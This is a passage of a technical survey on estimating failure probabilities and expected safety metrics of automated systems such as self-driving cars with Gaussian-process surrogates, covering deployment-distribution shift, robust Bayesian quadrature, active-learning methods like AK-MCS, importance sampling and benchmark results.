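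A third option is to partition the conditions and fit a separate Gaussian process in each part. This suits controllers that record which mode was active, because the analyst then knows which part each test belongs to. The boundary between the parts remains uncertain wherever there are no tests, and when the conditions have many dimensions, it may pass close to most of them. Each Gaussian process also has fewer tests to fit its kernel to.

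*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Integration with Tree-Based Models* (Zhu et al., 2020) replaces the Gaussian process with Bayesian additive regression trees. These model the metric as a sum of many small decision trees, each constant on rectangular regions, so they can represent jumps naturally. But the model gains little when the metric is smooth, needs many splits to fit a boundary that runs diagonally to the input axes, and requires simulation to compute the posterior.

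The developer can also keep a smooth surrogate and check it with $k$ further tests at conditions $X_1, \dots, X_k$ drawn at random from $p$. The corrected estimate is

$$\int m(x)\,p(x)\,dx + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(f(X_j) - m(X_j)\big).$$

Adding the average of $f(X) - m(X)$ over $k$ random tests to the surrogate's mean gives an estimate that is right on average for any metric with a finite mean, even if the surrogate is poor. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $f(X) - m(X)$ divided by $\sqrt k$, which is small when the surrogate is accurate. These random tests do not improve the surrogate, and they rarely reveal a failure region that contains only one in a thousand conditions.

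### What test results can refute

Test results can refute some smoothness assumptions. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is too small if two noise-free results differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their test conditions. Similarly, a bound $B$ on the metric's norm is too small if $\mathbf y^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y$ exceeds $B^2$. Under a prior with a fixed scale, the same quantity should be close to $n$, the number of tests. In the step example with ten tests and the smoother kernel, it is about 4,400, so a developer who made this check would reject the kernel.

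The last check doesn't work if the scale is fitted by maximum likelihood, because that sets the rescaled quantity to exactly $n$. Leave-one-out errors that are very large beside one gap and tiny everywhere else still suggest a jump. The fitted scale should also stabilize with more tests. If it keeps growing in proportion to $n$, as it does for the step, the formula from Karvonen and colleagues suggests that the metric is much rougher than the kernel assumes.

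No finite set of noise-free results can establish how many derivatives a metric has, because an infinitely smooth function and a function with a jump in every gap between tests can both fit the results exactly. As with the limits $L$ and $B$, the developer has to rely on knowledge of the system. The source code of a conventional controller lists the conditions under which it changes mode, so the developer can place tests on both sides of each change. A neural network has no such list, and even if its output is continuous in theory, it may change so steeply that the change would look like a jump in tests at any practical spacing.

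## When the deployment distribution is itself uncertain

So far we have assumed that the deployment distribution $p$ is known. In practice a developer has to estimate it from recorded traffic or early users, and it may change once the system is in use. A surrogate lets the developer study part of this problem with little computation, because the fitted Gaussian process describes the metric $f$ and does not depend on $p$.

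### One surrogate, many distributions

Replacing $p$ with any candidate distribution $q$ in the earlier formulas for $\bar m$ and $V$ gives $\bar m_q$ and $V_q$. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization*, use these formulas for arbitrary distributions over the conditions. The failure probability can be recomputed in the same way. These calculations require no new tests, and the existing tests need not have come from $q$. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) points out that direct sampling, by contrast, needs samples from the target distribution unless the analyst reweights them.

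We return to the driving example, with a prior mean of 5 m, $\sigma_0 = 2$ m and $\ell = 10$ km/h. The developer now runs three noise-free tests, at 20, 35 and 50 km/h, and measures distances of 6, 4 and 2 m. Two traffic mixes are plausible. In both, speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, but the mean is 30 km/h in the slow mix and 40 km/h in the fast mix. The earlier closed forms give an average distance of 4.60 m for the slow mix and 3.43 m for the fast mix. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.12 m.

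### Splitting the uncertainty

Now let a parameter $\theta$ index the candidate distributions $p_\theta$, and give $\theta$ a prior that reflects what the developer knows about traffic. Write $\bar f(\theta)$ for the expected metric under $p_\theta$, and $\bar m(\theta)$ and $V(\theta)$ for its posterior mean and variance. If what the developer knows about traffic is independent of what the tests revealed about $f$, the law of total variance gives

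$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar f(\theta)\big) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\bar m(\theta)\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(\theta)\big].$$

The first term comes from not knowing the traffic, the second from not knowing the metric.

If the two mixes are equally likely, the first term is $(1.175/2)^2 = 0.345$ m² and the second is 0.014 m². The total standard deviation is 0.60 m, and 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the traffic mix. Further tests of the car could at best reduce the standard deviation to about 0.59 m, assuming they left the two estimates unchanged, so a traffic survey would help far more.

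The probabilities here must describe uncertainty about which mix the town has. If the developer instead knows that half of all encounters come from each mix, then $p$ is known and equals the average of the two distributions. The expected distance is 4.02 m in both cases, but its standard deviation is only 0.08 m when the shares are known. Averaging the candidate distributions and then reporting $V$ for the result therefore leaves out the traffic term.

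### A worst-case limit on the effect of a shift

A prior on $\theta$ is often hard to defend. The alternative is to limit how far the true distribution $q$ can be from the assumed $p$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures that distance with a kernel. It is the largest difference in average between $p$ and $q$ for any function with an RKHS norm of at most 1:

$$D(p, q) = \sup_{\|g\|_k \le 1} \left| \int g(x)\,p(x)\,dx - \int g(x)\,q(x)\,dx \right|.$$

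Its square has an explicit form,

$$D(p, q)^2 = \iint k(x, x')\,\big(p(x) - q(x)\big)\big(p(x') - q(x')\big)\,dx\,dx'.$$

*Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for finitely many conditions, this becomes $(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}')^\top M (\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}')$, where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ are vectors of probabilities and $M$ is the kernel matrix.

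Dividing $f$ by its norm gives a function with norm 1, so the definition immediately implies

$$\left| \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx - \int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx \right| \le \|f\|_k\,D(p, q).$$

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, state the consequence for a whole set of distributions: if $D(p, q) \le \epsilon$, the mean under $q$ exceeds the mean under $p$ by at most $\epsilon\|f\|_k$. The bound requires $f$ to lie in the RKHS and the developer to know a limit on its norm, so the earlier objections to norm bounds apply here too. (With a constant prior mean, the norm is that of $f - m_0$, because a constant cancels in the difference.)

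For the two traffic mixes, $D$ is 0.84, so if $\|f - m_0\|_k$ is at most 3, the average distances can differ by at most 2.5 m, whatever the test results. Using the test results narrows this range. The proof of the earlier worst-case inequality also works with $p - q$ in place of $p$, and it shows that the true difference lies within $0.16\,\|f - m_0\|_k$ of the estimated 1.18 m. With the same limit on the norm, the difference is between 0.69 and 1.66 m.

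The radius $\epsilon$ has to come from somewhere. If $p$ is a list of $N$ independently recorded encounters and the kernel is scaled so that $k(x,x) = 1$, Staib and Jegelka's lemma says that the distance to the distribution that produced the records is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For 1,000 encounters and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.14, or 0.28 with $\sigma_0 = 2$. The rate at which it shrinks as $N$ grows does not depend on the number of conditions, $d$. The Wasserstein distance, a common alternative based on how far probability has to move, shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, so with ten conditions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many records.

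A radius chosen this way covers the error from having a finite sample, but not later changes in traffic. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shifted test data progressively further from the training data and found that the loss began to exceed the guaranteed limit roughly when the estimated MMD passed the assumed radius of 0.5.

### Searching for the worst mix

Nguyen and colleagues address a design problem in which the developer can still adjust the system. The metric $f(a, x)$ depends on a setting $a$ as well as the conditions $x$, high values are good, and $p$ is known only through $n$ recorded conditions. Their method, distributionally robust Bayesian quadrature optimization, looks for the setting with the best average under the least favourable reweighting of those records. The allowed weights $q_i$ satisfy

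$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n q_i - 1)^2 \le \rho.$$

At $\rho = 0$ every record keeps weight $1/n$. At $\rho = (n-1)/2$ all the weight can fall on the single worst record.

For a fixed setting, the worst average is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations below the ordinary average. If the recorded distances average 4 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, then for $\rho = 0.1$ the worst average is no more than 0.67 m lower. If $\rho = C^2/(2n)$, the maximum reduction is $C$ standard errors, so a radius of that size protects against little more than sampling error.

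The minimum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so the formulas for $\bar m_q$ and $V_q$ do not give a posterior for the worst case. The algorithm therefore draws a whole function from the posterior, much as Oakley does for quantiles, and uses a bisection search to find the worst weights for each setting. It picks the setting with the best worst-case average and tests it under the recorded condition where the surrogate is least certain. Each step requires one real test, plus computation to simulate the function and search over settings.

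In an artificial problem with ten recorded conditions, the setting that looked best on the records scored −0.59 there. Under the true distribution no setting scores above −0.69, and the one that is actually best looks worse on the records. Standard methods pursued the false optimum, and the robust method did not. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned an image classifier on handwritten digits, treating ten subsets of the training data as the conditions. Over 20 repetitions, the average test error was 1.32% with $\rho = 5$, compared with 1.63% to 1.82% for the standard methods. But with ten subsets, all the weight can fall on one subset whenever $\rho$ is above 4.5, so the best result came from ignoring the mix and optimising the worst subset. At $\rho = 0.1$ the error was 1.97%, worse than every standard method.

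Reweighting records cannot add conditions that nobody recorded. Staib and Jegelka raise this objection to the whole family of distances that includes the one above, and prefer the MMD for this reason. Kirschner and colleagues build a similar optimiser on the MMD and find the worst mix by solving a convex problem with one variable per condition. They warn that the algorithm may never find the robust setting if some conditions never occur during learning and the developer cannot choose to test them. The MMD version is also slower. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) reports that the computation time grows with the square of the number of conditions, and proposes faster alternatives.

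*Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation* (2021) extends the idea to finding settings that keep the probability of meeting a threshold high under uncertain conditions. This target is closer to a failure probability than to a mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) extends it to conditions that vary continuously. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) replaces the search for the worst distribution with a penalty equal to twice the radius times a Lipschitz constant. The penalty is fast to compute, but the developer again needs a limit on how quickly the metric changes.

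### When the metric depends on the scenario

Reusing one surrogate works when $\theta$ changes only how often conditions occur. Sometimes $\theta$ changes the metric as well. A town's climate, for example, affects both how fast people drive and how well the car brakes. Chen, Naslidnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Bayesian Quadrature*, estimate the whole curve

$$\bar f(\theta) = \int f(x, \theta)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx$$

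in two stages. The analyst picks $T$ values of $\theta$, runs $N$ tests at each, and applies ordinary Bayesian quadrature to each group. A second Gaussian process then treats the $T$ estimates as noisy measurements of the curve, with each estimate's $V$ as its noise variance. The result is an estimate with an uncertainty for every $\theta$, including values at which there were no tests.

Solving the equations takes time proportional to $TN^3 + T^3$. Fitting a single Gaussian process over $x$ and $\theta$ together takes time proportional to $T^3N^3$, which is about 2,400 times as much when $T = N = 50$. In the paper's experiments, the joint model was about as accurate but took 10 to 100 times as much computation. These figures exclude the $TN$ tests themselves, which for a real vehicle will usually take most of the total time.

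Under smoothness conditions, the error is at most the sum of two terms, one that falls roughly as $N^{-s/d}$, where $s$ is the kernel's order, and one that falls as $T^{-1/4}$. More tests at the same few values of $\theta$ therefore shrink only the first term. In an epidemic model where $\theta$ described prior beliefs about the infection rate, the method estimated the expected peak of infections more accurately than importance sampling and two regression methods. Its intervals were less reliable. In a linear regression example, they were too narrow at $N = T = 10$ and too wide with more data, and Chen and colleagues advise against relying on them when there are few tests.

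*Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol, 2025) adds an outer average and estimates $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\bar f(\theta))]$ for a chosen function $\phi$. With $\phi(u) = u^2$, subtracting the squared mean gives the variance due to $\theta$. By the paper's estimates, reaching an error of 0.01 takes between 1 million and 100 million tests with plain nested sampling, about 10,000 with the best existing sampling method, and a few hundred or a few thousand with the proposed method. These figures describe how the number of tests scales and assume smooth functions in few dimensions. The fast rate does not apply when estimating the probability that the expected distance falls below a required level, because that requires a discontinuous $\phi$.

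### Beyond the tested conditions

Suppose the developer of the car that was tested three times is asked about a motorway, where speeds have a mean of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The formulas still give an answer, which the table shows for the original prior mean and for a prior mean of 2 m.

| Mean speed | Estimate, prior mean 5 m | Estimate, prior mean 2 m | Standard deviation |
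|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.60 m | 4.56 m | 0.12 m |
| 40 km/h | 3.43 m | 3.38 m | 0.12 m |
| 80 km/h | 4.78 m | 1.98 m | 1.51 m |

Measured distances fell steadily from 6 m to 2 m as speed rose, yet the original surrogate predicts a larger distance on the motorway than in town. The surrogate returns to its prior far from the data, as in the earlier single-test example, so the estimate is the analyst's guess from before testing. The larger standard deviation is a useful warning, but it also comes from the assumed or fitted $\sigma_0$. A straight-line prior mean fitted to the three results would be no safer, because it predicts −2 m at 80 km/h.

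A simple check is to compare $V_q$ with its value before any tests. In this example the tests leave 0.6% of the prior variance for either town mix and 99% for the motorway. The MMD is less informative at such distances because it cannot exceed 2.15 for mixes with this spread, however fast the traffic, and it is already 2.13 between the slow mix and the motorway.

The remedy is to test the surrogate under conditions that are likely in the plausible distributions. Helin, Stuart and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems*, prove a related result for surrogates that help infer unknown parameters. They show that the error that matters is weighted by the target distribution, so the tests should lie where that distribution has mass. They note that this is circular when the target is unknown. With several candidate distributions, a developer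 can at least spread the tests over all of them.

Even inside the tested range, a new mix of conditions can make the surrogate's estimate of the average less accurate. Weiland, Karvonen and Hennig (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature*, point out that a single length scale is a compromise when the metric varies quickly in one region and slowly in another. Poor predictions in the fast-varying region hardly affect the average if the old mix rarely includes those conditions, but they have a large effect if the new mix concentrates on them. Their method splits the conditions into boxes with separate kernels when the improvement in fit is large enough to justify the extra parameters.

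### When the metric itself changes

Reweighting assumes that the car responds to given conditions as it did in the tests. A software update, worn brakes or a gap between simulator and road can break that assumption. Let $f_0$ be the metric during testing and $f_1$ the metric in use. The error from applying the old average to the new situation splits into two parts:

$$\int f_1\,q\,dx - \int f_0\,p\,dx = \int f_0\,(q - p)\,dx + \int (f_1 - f_0)\,q\,dx.$$

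The surrogate can estimate the first part for any $q$, but it has no information about the second. If an update makes the car pass everyone half a metre closer, all three estimates in the table are half a metre too high, and their standard deviations don't change.

Old tests remain useful only if the developer can bound how much the metric has changed. If $|f_1(x) - f_0(x)| \le \Delta$ for every condition $x$, the expected metric changes by at most $\Delta$, and the share of conditions with a distance of at most $t$ is no larger than the old share with a distance of at most $t + \Delta$. This bound on the new failure probability can be many times the old failure probability if many encounters were just above the threshold $t$.

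The two kinds of change also require different data to detect. The developer can detect a new traffic mix from logs of speed and visibility, without measuring distances. A change in $f$ does not affect those logs, so the developer can detect it only by measuring the metric again and comparing the results with the surrogate's predictions.

Whether a change is in $f$ or in $p$ depends partly on the choice of $x$. In the earlier example of pedestrians' clothing, a shift to darker clothes in winter changes $f$ if $x$ omits colour. If $x$ includes colour and the tests varied it, the same shift is a change in $p$, which the surrogate can handle.

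The deployment distribution can also depend on how the car behaves, for example if owners stop using it wherever it brakes abruptly. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) studies how to choose tests when the target distribution depends on the unknown function, and describes this problem as new to the active learning literature.

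## Numerical experiments on problems with known failure probabilities

When a formula defines the metric and the researcher chooses the deployment distribution, the true failure probability is easy to compute by evaluating the formula up to a billion times. The researcher then gives the estimation method only a few dozen or a few hundred evaluations and measures its error as the difference between its estimate and the true value. Repeating the experiment from new random starting points also shows how often the method's interval contains the true value, which is the interval's coverage. Researchers can't measure error or coverage this way for a real car because its true failure probability is unknown.

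### The test functions

Structural engineers test these methods on formulas that they call limit-state functions, for which failure usually means a value of zero or less. One of the most common is the four-branch system. It has two independent standard normal inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$, the metric is

$$f = \min\big\{\,3 + 0.2v^2 - u,\;\; 3 + 0.2v^2 + u,\;\; \sqrt2\,v + k/\sqrt2,\;\; -\sqrt2\,v + k/\sqrt2\,\big\}.$$

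The system fails if $|u| \ge 3 + 0.2v^2$ or $|v| \ge k/2$, so there are four failure regions around a safe centre, two with curved boundaries and two with straight ones. For $k = 7$, Moran and Morato computed a failure probability of 0.00222 from a billion evaluations. Each straight-sided region contributes $\Phi(-3.5)$, or 0.00023, so a method that misses one of them gives an estimate about 10% too low. For $k = 6$, the failure probability is 0.00446, and missing one straight-sided region makes the estimate 30% too low.

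Papers use the same name for different problems. The failure probability is 0.21 in Sorokin and Rao's version, while Renganathan and Booth count high values as failures, which moves the failure region to the centre. A budget that was enough in one paper is therefore weak evidence of the budget needed in another.

These functions omit much of what makes safety metrics difficult. They have no noise and no jumps, although the minimum in the four-branch formula produces kinks. The inputs are independent, and the researcher knows their distribution exactly. Even a problem with many inputs can be simple. Moran and Morato's largest problem has 40 inputs, but its metric is a constant minus their sum.

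### AK-MCS step by step

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published AK-MCS in 2011, and many later methods build on it. The letters stand for active learning, Kriging (another name for Gaussian process regression) and Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of conditions from $p$, say a million, without running the system at any of them.
2. Run the system at about ten conditions and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
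3. At every sampled condition, compute the ratio $U(x) = |m(x) - t|/s(x)$.
4. If the smallest ratio is below 2, run the system at that condition, refit the surrogate and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.
5. Estimate the failure probability as the share of sampled conditions with $m(x) \le t$. If there are too few of them for a precise estimate, enlarge the sample and continue.

The ratio $U$ is the number of posterior standard deviations between the surrogate's prediction and the threshold. If the surrogate's uncertainty estimate is correct, the prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold with probability $\Phi(-U)$.

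We use the driving surrogate with three tests, at 20, 35 and 50 km/h, and count a distance of half a metre or less as a failure.

| Speed | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Ratio $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 3.02 m | 0.60 m | 4.2 |
| 60 km/h | 3.24 m | 1.55 m | 1.8 |
| 80 km/h | 4.97 m | 2.00 m | 2.2 |

The ratio is lowest at about 60 km/h, so the analyst tests there next. At 80 km/h the surrogate is back at its prior, yet the ratio is above 2 because the prior mean of 5 m is more than two prior standard deviations from the threshold. Unless refitting the kernel changes this, the analyst will stop without testing at motorway speeds, where the surrogate's predicted probability of failure is 1.3%.

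### What a ratio of 2 allows

A ratio of 2 means a 2.3% chance of misclassifying a condition. Whether that matters depends on how rare failures are and how many conditions have a ratio near 2. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.0001, so about 100 of the million sampled conditions fail. The table shows how many further failures the analyst should expect to miss if every condition classed as safe had the same ratio.

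| Ratio at every safe condition | Chance of error per condition | Expected missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 22,700 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 32 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

In practice the ratio rises quickly away from the boundary, and most conditions are far above 2. The expected number of missed failures stays below 10, a tenth of the true number of failures, only if no more than about 440 of the million conditions have a ratio of 2. AK-MCS checks only the smallest ratio, not how many conditions are close to it. In the driving example, if one encounter in a hundred happens at 80 km/h, those encounters add 0.00013 to the expected failure probability.

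The rule can also waste tests, because a single sampled condition with a ratio of 1.9 keeps the analyst testing although it represents a millionth of the deployment distribution. Averaging $\Phi(-U)$ over the whole sample and comparing it with the estimated failure probability is more informative. Sorokin and Rao's interval uses this average, and the stopping rule of Dang and colleagues uses a similar one. All these checks depend on $s(x)$, so none would have revealed the tent-shaped failure hidden between two tests.

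### Choosing tests by their effect on the estimate

AK-MCS looks for the condition whose classification is least certain. Bect and co-workers proposed a different aim in 2012, which is to choose the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the failure probability itself. The analyst picks the condition $x$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{post}}(P_F \mid \text{result at } x)\big].$$

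The result at $x$ is unknown before the test, so the analyst considers the values that are likely under the surrogate, updates the surrogate for each one, computes the variance that would remain, and averages these variances. To save computation, the analyst can replace the variance with an upper bound, such as the Cauchy-Schwarz bound.

This criterion accounts for $p$ and the correlations between conditions. A test at 80 km/h reduces uncertainty at all nearby speeds, so if a fifth of encounters happen on the motorway, it may be more useful than a test at 60 km/h. However, the criterion takes longer to compute. Moran and Morato measured computing time for a related look-ahead rule, which picks the test expected to reduce the surrogate's classification error most. Choosing 200 tests took about three hours with that rule and 25 to 30 minutes with rules like the one in AK-MCS. The difference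 hardly matters if each test takes ten minutes, because running all 200 then takes about 33 hours.

### Results for estimates taken from the surrogate

Moran and Morato compared eleven rules for choosing tests on seven problems. Each run began with ten tests and ended at a fixed number, 200 for problems with two inputs and 500 for the others. They repeated every run from 15 random starting designs and recorded how many tests each rule needed to bring the relative error below a target. Because the runs ended at a fixed number of tests, they tested how AK-MCS chooses tests but not its stopping rule.

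After each test, the surrogate's failure probability was estimated from ten million random conditions. This causes a difficulty with the targets, because the estimate has sampling error even if the surrogate is perfect. The formula for direct sampling gives the relative standard error.

| Problem (inputs) | Failure probability | Sampling error | Error target | Median tests, AK-MCS rule | Median tests, look-ahead rule |
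|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, $k=6$ (2) | 0.00446 | 0.47% | 0.1% | over 200 | over 200 |
| Four-branch, $k=7$ (2) | 0.00222 | 0.67% | 0.2% | over 200 | 162 |
| Hat (2) | 0.00039 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 117 | 100 |
| Himmelblau (2) | 0.00017 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 152 | over 200 |
| Nonlinear oscillator (6) | 0.0286 | 0.18% | 0.05% | 229 | 218 |
| Two-mass oscillator (8) | 0.00476 | 0.46% | 10% | 139 | 139 |
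| Sum of inputs (40) | 0.00198 | 0.71% | 7% | 170 | 238 |

On the first five problems, the sampling error is three to five times the target. With $k = 6$, even a perfect surrogate would meet the target in only about one estimate in six, so chance explains part of the differences between rules. The AK-MCS rule does seem slow on the four-branch system, where its median error was among the largest throughout and it often needed nearly twice as many tests as other rules for similar accuracy. On the last two problems, where the targets are well above the sampling error, the AK-MCS rule had the best average rank of the eleven rules on the two-mass oscillator and came eighth on the sum of 40 inputs.

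On the four-branch system with $k = 6$, Moran and Morato also found that the AK-MCS rule left a small posterior spread in the failure probability even though the estimate's error was relatively large. Part of this gap may again be sampling error, which the posterior spread does not include. They also saw errors rise again late in some runs with 40 inputs. They attribute this to tests clustering near the failure boundary, which made the fitted length scales very short and predictions elsewhere worse.

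Dang and colleagues applied their own method, including the stopping rule described earlier, to five problems, with 20 runs for each method they compared.

| Problem | Inputs | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two linear functions | 2 | 25 |
| Ishigami function | 3 | 197 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 6 | 25 |
| Truss with 52 bars | 15 | 40 |
| Seepage under a dam | 5 | 35 |

The Ishigami function, a combination of sines, needed about five times as many tests as the truss, even though the truss has five times as many inputs. The shape of the metric evidently mattered more than the number of inputs. An older surrogate method needed 45, 239 and 34 tests on the first three problems. Graphs show average estimates close to the reference values down to probabilities of about 0.00005, but the paper gives no numerical errors. The reference values for the truss and the dam come from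 a million runs, which produce about 50 failures at a probability of 0.00005, so the reference has a standard error of 14% there.

Sorokin and Rao's five successes are weaker evidence than they may seem. A method whose intervals contain the true value only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five independent trials about 5% of the time. Also, failure was far from rare in four of the five problems, with probabilities between 0.16 and 0.5.

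### The residual correction

All the methods so far take their final answer from the surrogate, so the answer is wrong if the surrogate is wrong. The residual correction, introduced earlier as a check on smooth surrogates, removes this dependence by adding the average of $f - m$ over fresh random tests to the surrogate's mean, $\int m(x)\,p(x)\,dx$. The expected value of that average is $\bar f - \int m(x)\,p(x)\,dx$, so the surrogate's mean cancels and the expected total is $\bar f$ for any $m$.

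Suppose the metric has a standard deviation of 0.3 over the deployment distribution, the residual $f - m$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the analyst runs 100 fresh tests. The standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.030$ for direct sampling and $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$ for the corrected estimate. Direct sampling would need 3,600 tests to match the corrected estimate. If fitting the surrogate took 200 tests, a fair comparison is with 300 direct tests, which give a standard error of 0.017. If the surrogate is so poor that the residual varies more than the metric, the corrected estimate is less precise than direct sampling.

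The correction requires fresh tests not used to fit the surrogate, and it works poorly for rare failures. Suppose the failure probability is 0.0001 and the surrogate misclassifies one condition in 100,000. In 100 fresh tests, the analyst has a 99.9% chance of seeing no disagreement, which makes the correction zero. The correction's true standard error is 0.0003, three times the failure probability, but the analyst cannot detect this from a run without disagreements. From such a run, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the surrogate misclassifies less than 3% of conditions.

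### Importance sampling with real evaluations

For rare failures, the analyst can use the surrogate to decide where to test and let the real system decide what counts as a failure. With $M$ tests drawn from a density $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat P_F = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf 1\{f(X_i) \le t\}\,\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}.$$

The expected value of each term is $\int \mathbf 1\{f(x) \le t\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = P_F$. The surrogate does not appear in this calculation, so its errors cannot bias the estimate. The analyst needs to know $p$ and $q$ well enough to compute their ratio, and $q$ must be positive wherever failures can occur. The ideal $q$ is $p$ restricted to the failure region and divided by $P_F$. Every test would then fail and have weight $P_F$, so one test would suffice, but constructing this density requires already knowing $P_F$.

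Renganathan and Booth approximate it by drawing ten million conditions from $p$, computing the surrogate's failure probability at each, and building a smooth density that favours conditions where failure is likely. They mix this density with $p$, giving $p$ a share that starts at 0.3 and slowly falls. They then draw five tests from the mixture, refit the surrogate and repeat.

Mixing in $p$ protects against failure regions that the surrogate has missed, but only on average. Suppose $p$ makes up 10% of the sampling mixture and the surrogate gives zero probability to a failure region that holds 0.1% of the deployment distribution. With 500 tests, there is a 95% chance that none lands in the region, which makes the estimate 0.001 too low. If one does, its importance weight is 10 and it adds 0.02 to the estimate, twenty times the region's true contribution. The estimator is unbiased because these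 errors average out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the procedure once will probably get an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error.

Sorokin and Rao warn that using the same tests to build the sampling density and to compute the estimate introduces bias. Renganathan and Booth reuse tests, weighting each one by the average of all the densities they used. Their proof that this is unbiased treats those densities as fixed in advance, but the later ones depend on earlier results. An analyst can avoid this problem by weighting each test only by the density it was drawn from, though the weights then vary more.

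The paper's preferred estimator adds a residual correction to the surrogate's failure probability, but it computes that correction from the tests that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free results passes exactly through them, so the surrogate and the real system always agree at those tests. By the paper's definitions, the correction is then zero however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere, and the estimate equals the one from the mean-only shortcut. To correct for surrogate error, the analyst would have to compare each new test result with the surrogate's prediction from before that test.

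The estimator nevertheless did well, which suggests that the surrogates were accurate. Renganathan and Booth ran each experiment ten times.

| Problem (inputs) | Stated failure probability | Budget | Tests before the estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function (2) | 0.00199 | 505 | about 100 |
| Herbie function, higher threshold (2) | 0.000091 | 505 | about 200 |
| Bending beam (4) | 0.00035 | 300 | about 75 |
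| Rotating shaft (5) | 0.0000047 | 1,050 | under 100 |

The Herbie function has several peaks. In one run, the five starting tests missed three of its four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th test. On this function, importance sampling without the surrogate term consistently underestimated the failure probability, as one would expect if rare large weights contribute part of the total. An earlier method that combines Gaussian processes with importance sampling overestimated it. The paper shows the errors only in graphs. The reference value for the shaft comes from 50 million simulated cases, of which about 235 failed, so it is uncertain by 6 or 7%.

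Some of the stated probabilities do not match the printed definitions. With the printed threshold of 2, the Herbie function has a failure probability of roughly 0.09, while a threshold of 2.1 would give about 0.002. For the paper's four-branch problem, the printed settings give 0.042 and 0.0010 instead of the stated 0.0231 and 0.00071. The estimates converge to the stated values, so the experiments probably used settings other than those printed, but a reader cannot reproduce the experiments from the text.

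### Coverage

None of these four studies measured coverage. Sorokin and Rao show single runs, Dang and colleagues plot their uncertainty limit without counting how often the error stayed within it, and Moran and Morato report the posterior spread but no intervals. Renganathan and Booth plot the range of ten estimates, which shows how much the estimates vary between runs but not whether an interval from one run would contain the true value.

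Ten or fifteen runs would be too few in any case, because even if the interval contained the true value in all 15, its coverage could plausibly be as low as 82%. Confirming 95% coverage to within two percentage points takes about 475 runs. At Moran and Morato's half an hour per run, that is about 240 hours of computing, which a research group could finish in a day on a cluster.

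## Simulation studies of vehicles, aircraft and industrial controllers

The following studies replace the test formula with a program that simulates a vehicle or a plant. Researchers can still obtain a reference value if they can run the simulator thousands of times, but that value describes the simulator, not the real machine. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023. The most recent study, from 2026, goes beyond estimating a failure probability and uses a surrogate to help decide whether to approve a controller.

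### Accident rates in recorded traffic

The most thorough accuracy check comes from the cut-in scenario of Gong and colleagues. They took the gap between the cars and its rate of change from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a driving study at the University of Michigan. In the simulator, the car that cuts in travels at a constant 20 m/s. A standard formula sets the automated car's acceleration from its speed and the gap every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds. The simulation takes so little compute that they could run every recorded cut-in and calculate the exact accident rate for that dataset.

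The surrogate was a GP with a squared exponential kernel. After 16 random tests, the method chose each new test to most reduce the Cauchy-Schwarz upper bound on the accident rate's posterior standard deviation. To save computation, it assumed that the result of a candidate test would equal the surrogate's prediction. Over 200 repetitions, the middle 70% of estimates lay within 10% of the true rate after 83 tests. An earlier importance sampling method needed 121 tests for similar accuracy, and it also required a simplified model of the car that takes negligible computation to run.

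Developers often have a second, less accurate simulator that needs less computation, though not a negligible amount. The paper models the accurate metric in this case as $f_h(x) = f_l(x) + d(x)$, where $f_l$ is the rough simulator's metric and $d$ is the difference, with a separate GP for each. Before every test, the method finds the most informative condition for each simulator, then picks the option with the larger expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of computation. The rough simulators in the experiment were the same program with longer time steps. An accident now meant a smallest gap below 3 m, which happened in 0.149% of the recorded events. The table measures computation in equivalent accurate runs and uses the same accuracy criterion as before.

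| Time step of the rough simulator | Cost of one rough run | Accident rate from the rough simulator alone | Total cost to meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rough simulator | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 | 8% too low | 42 |
| 1 s | 0.2 | 19% too low | 38 |
| 2 s | 0.1 | 25% too low | 39 |
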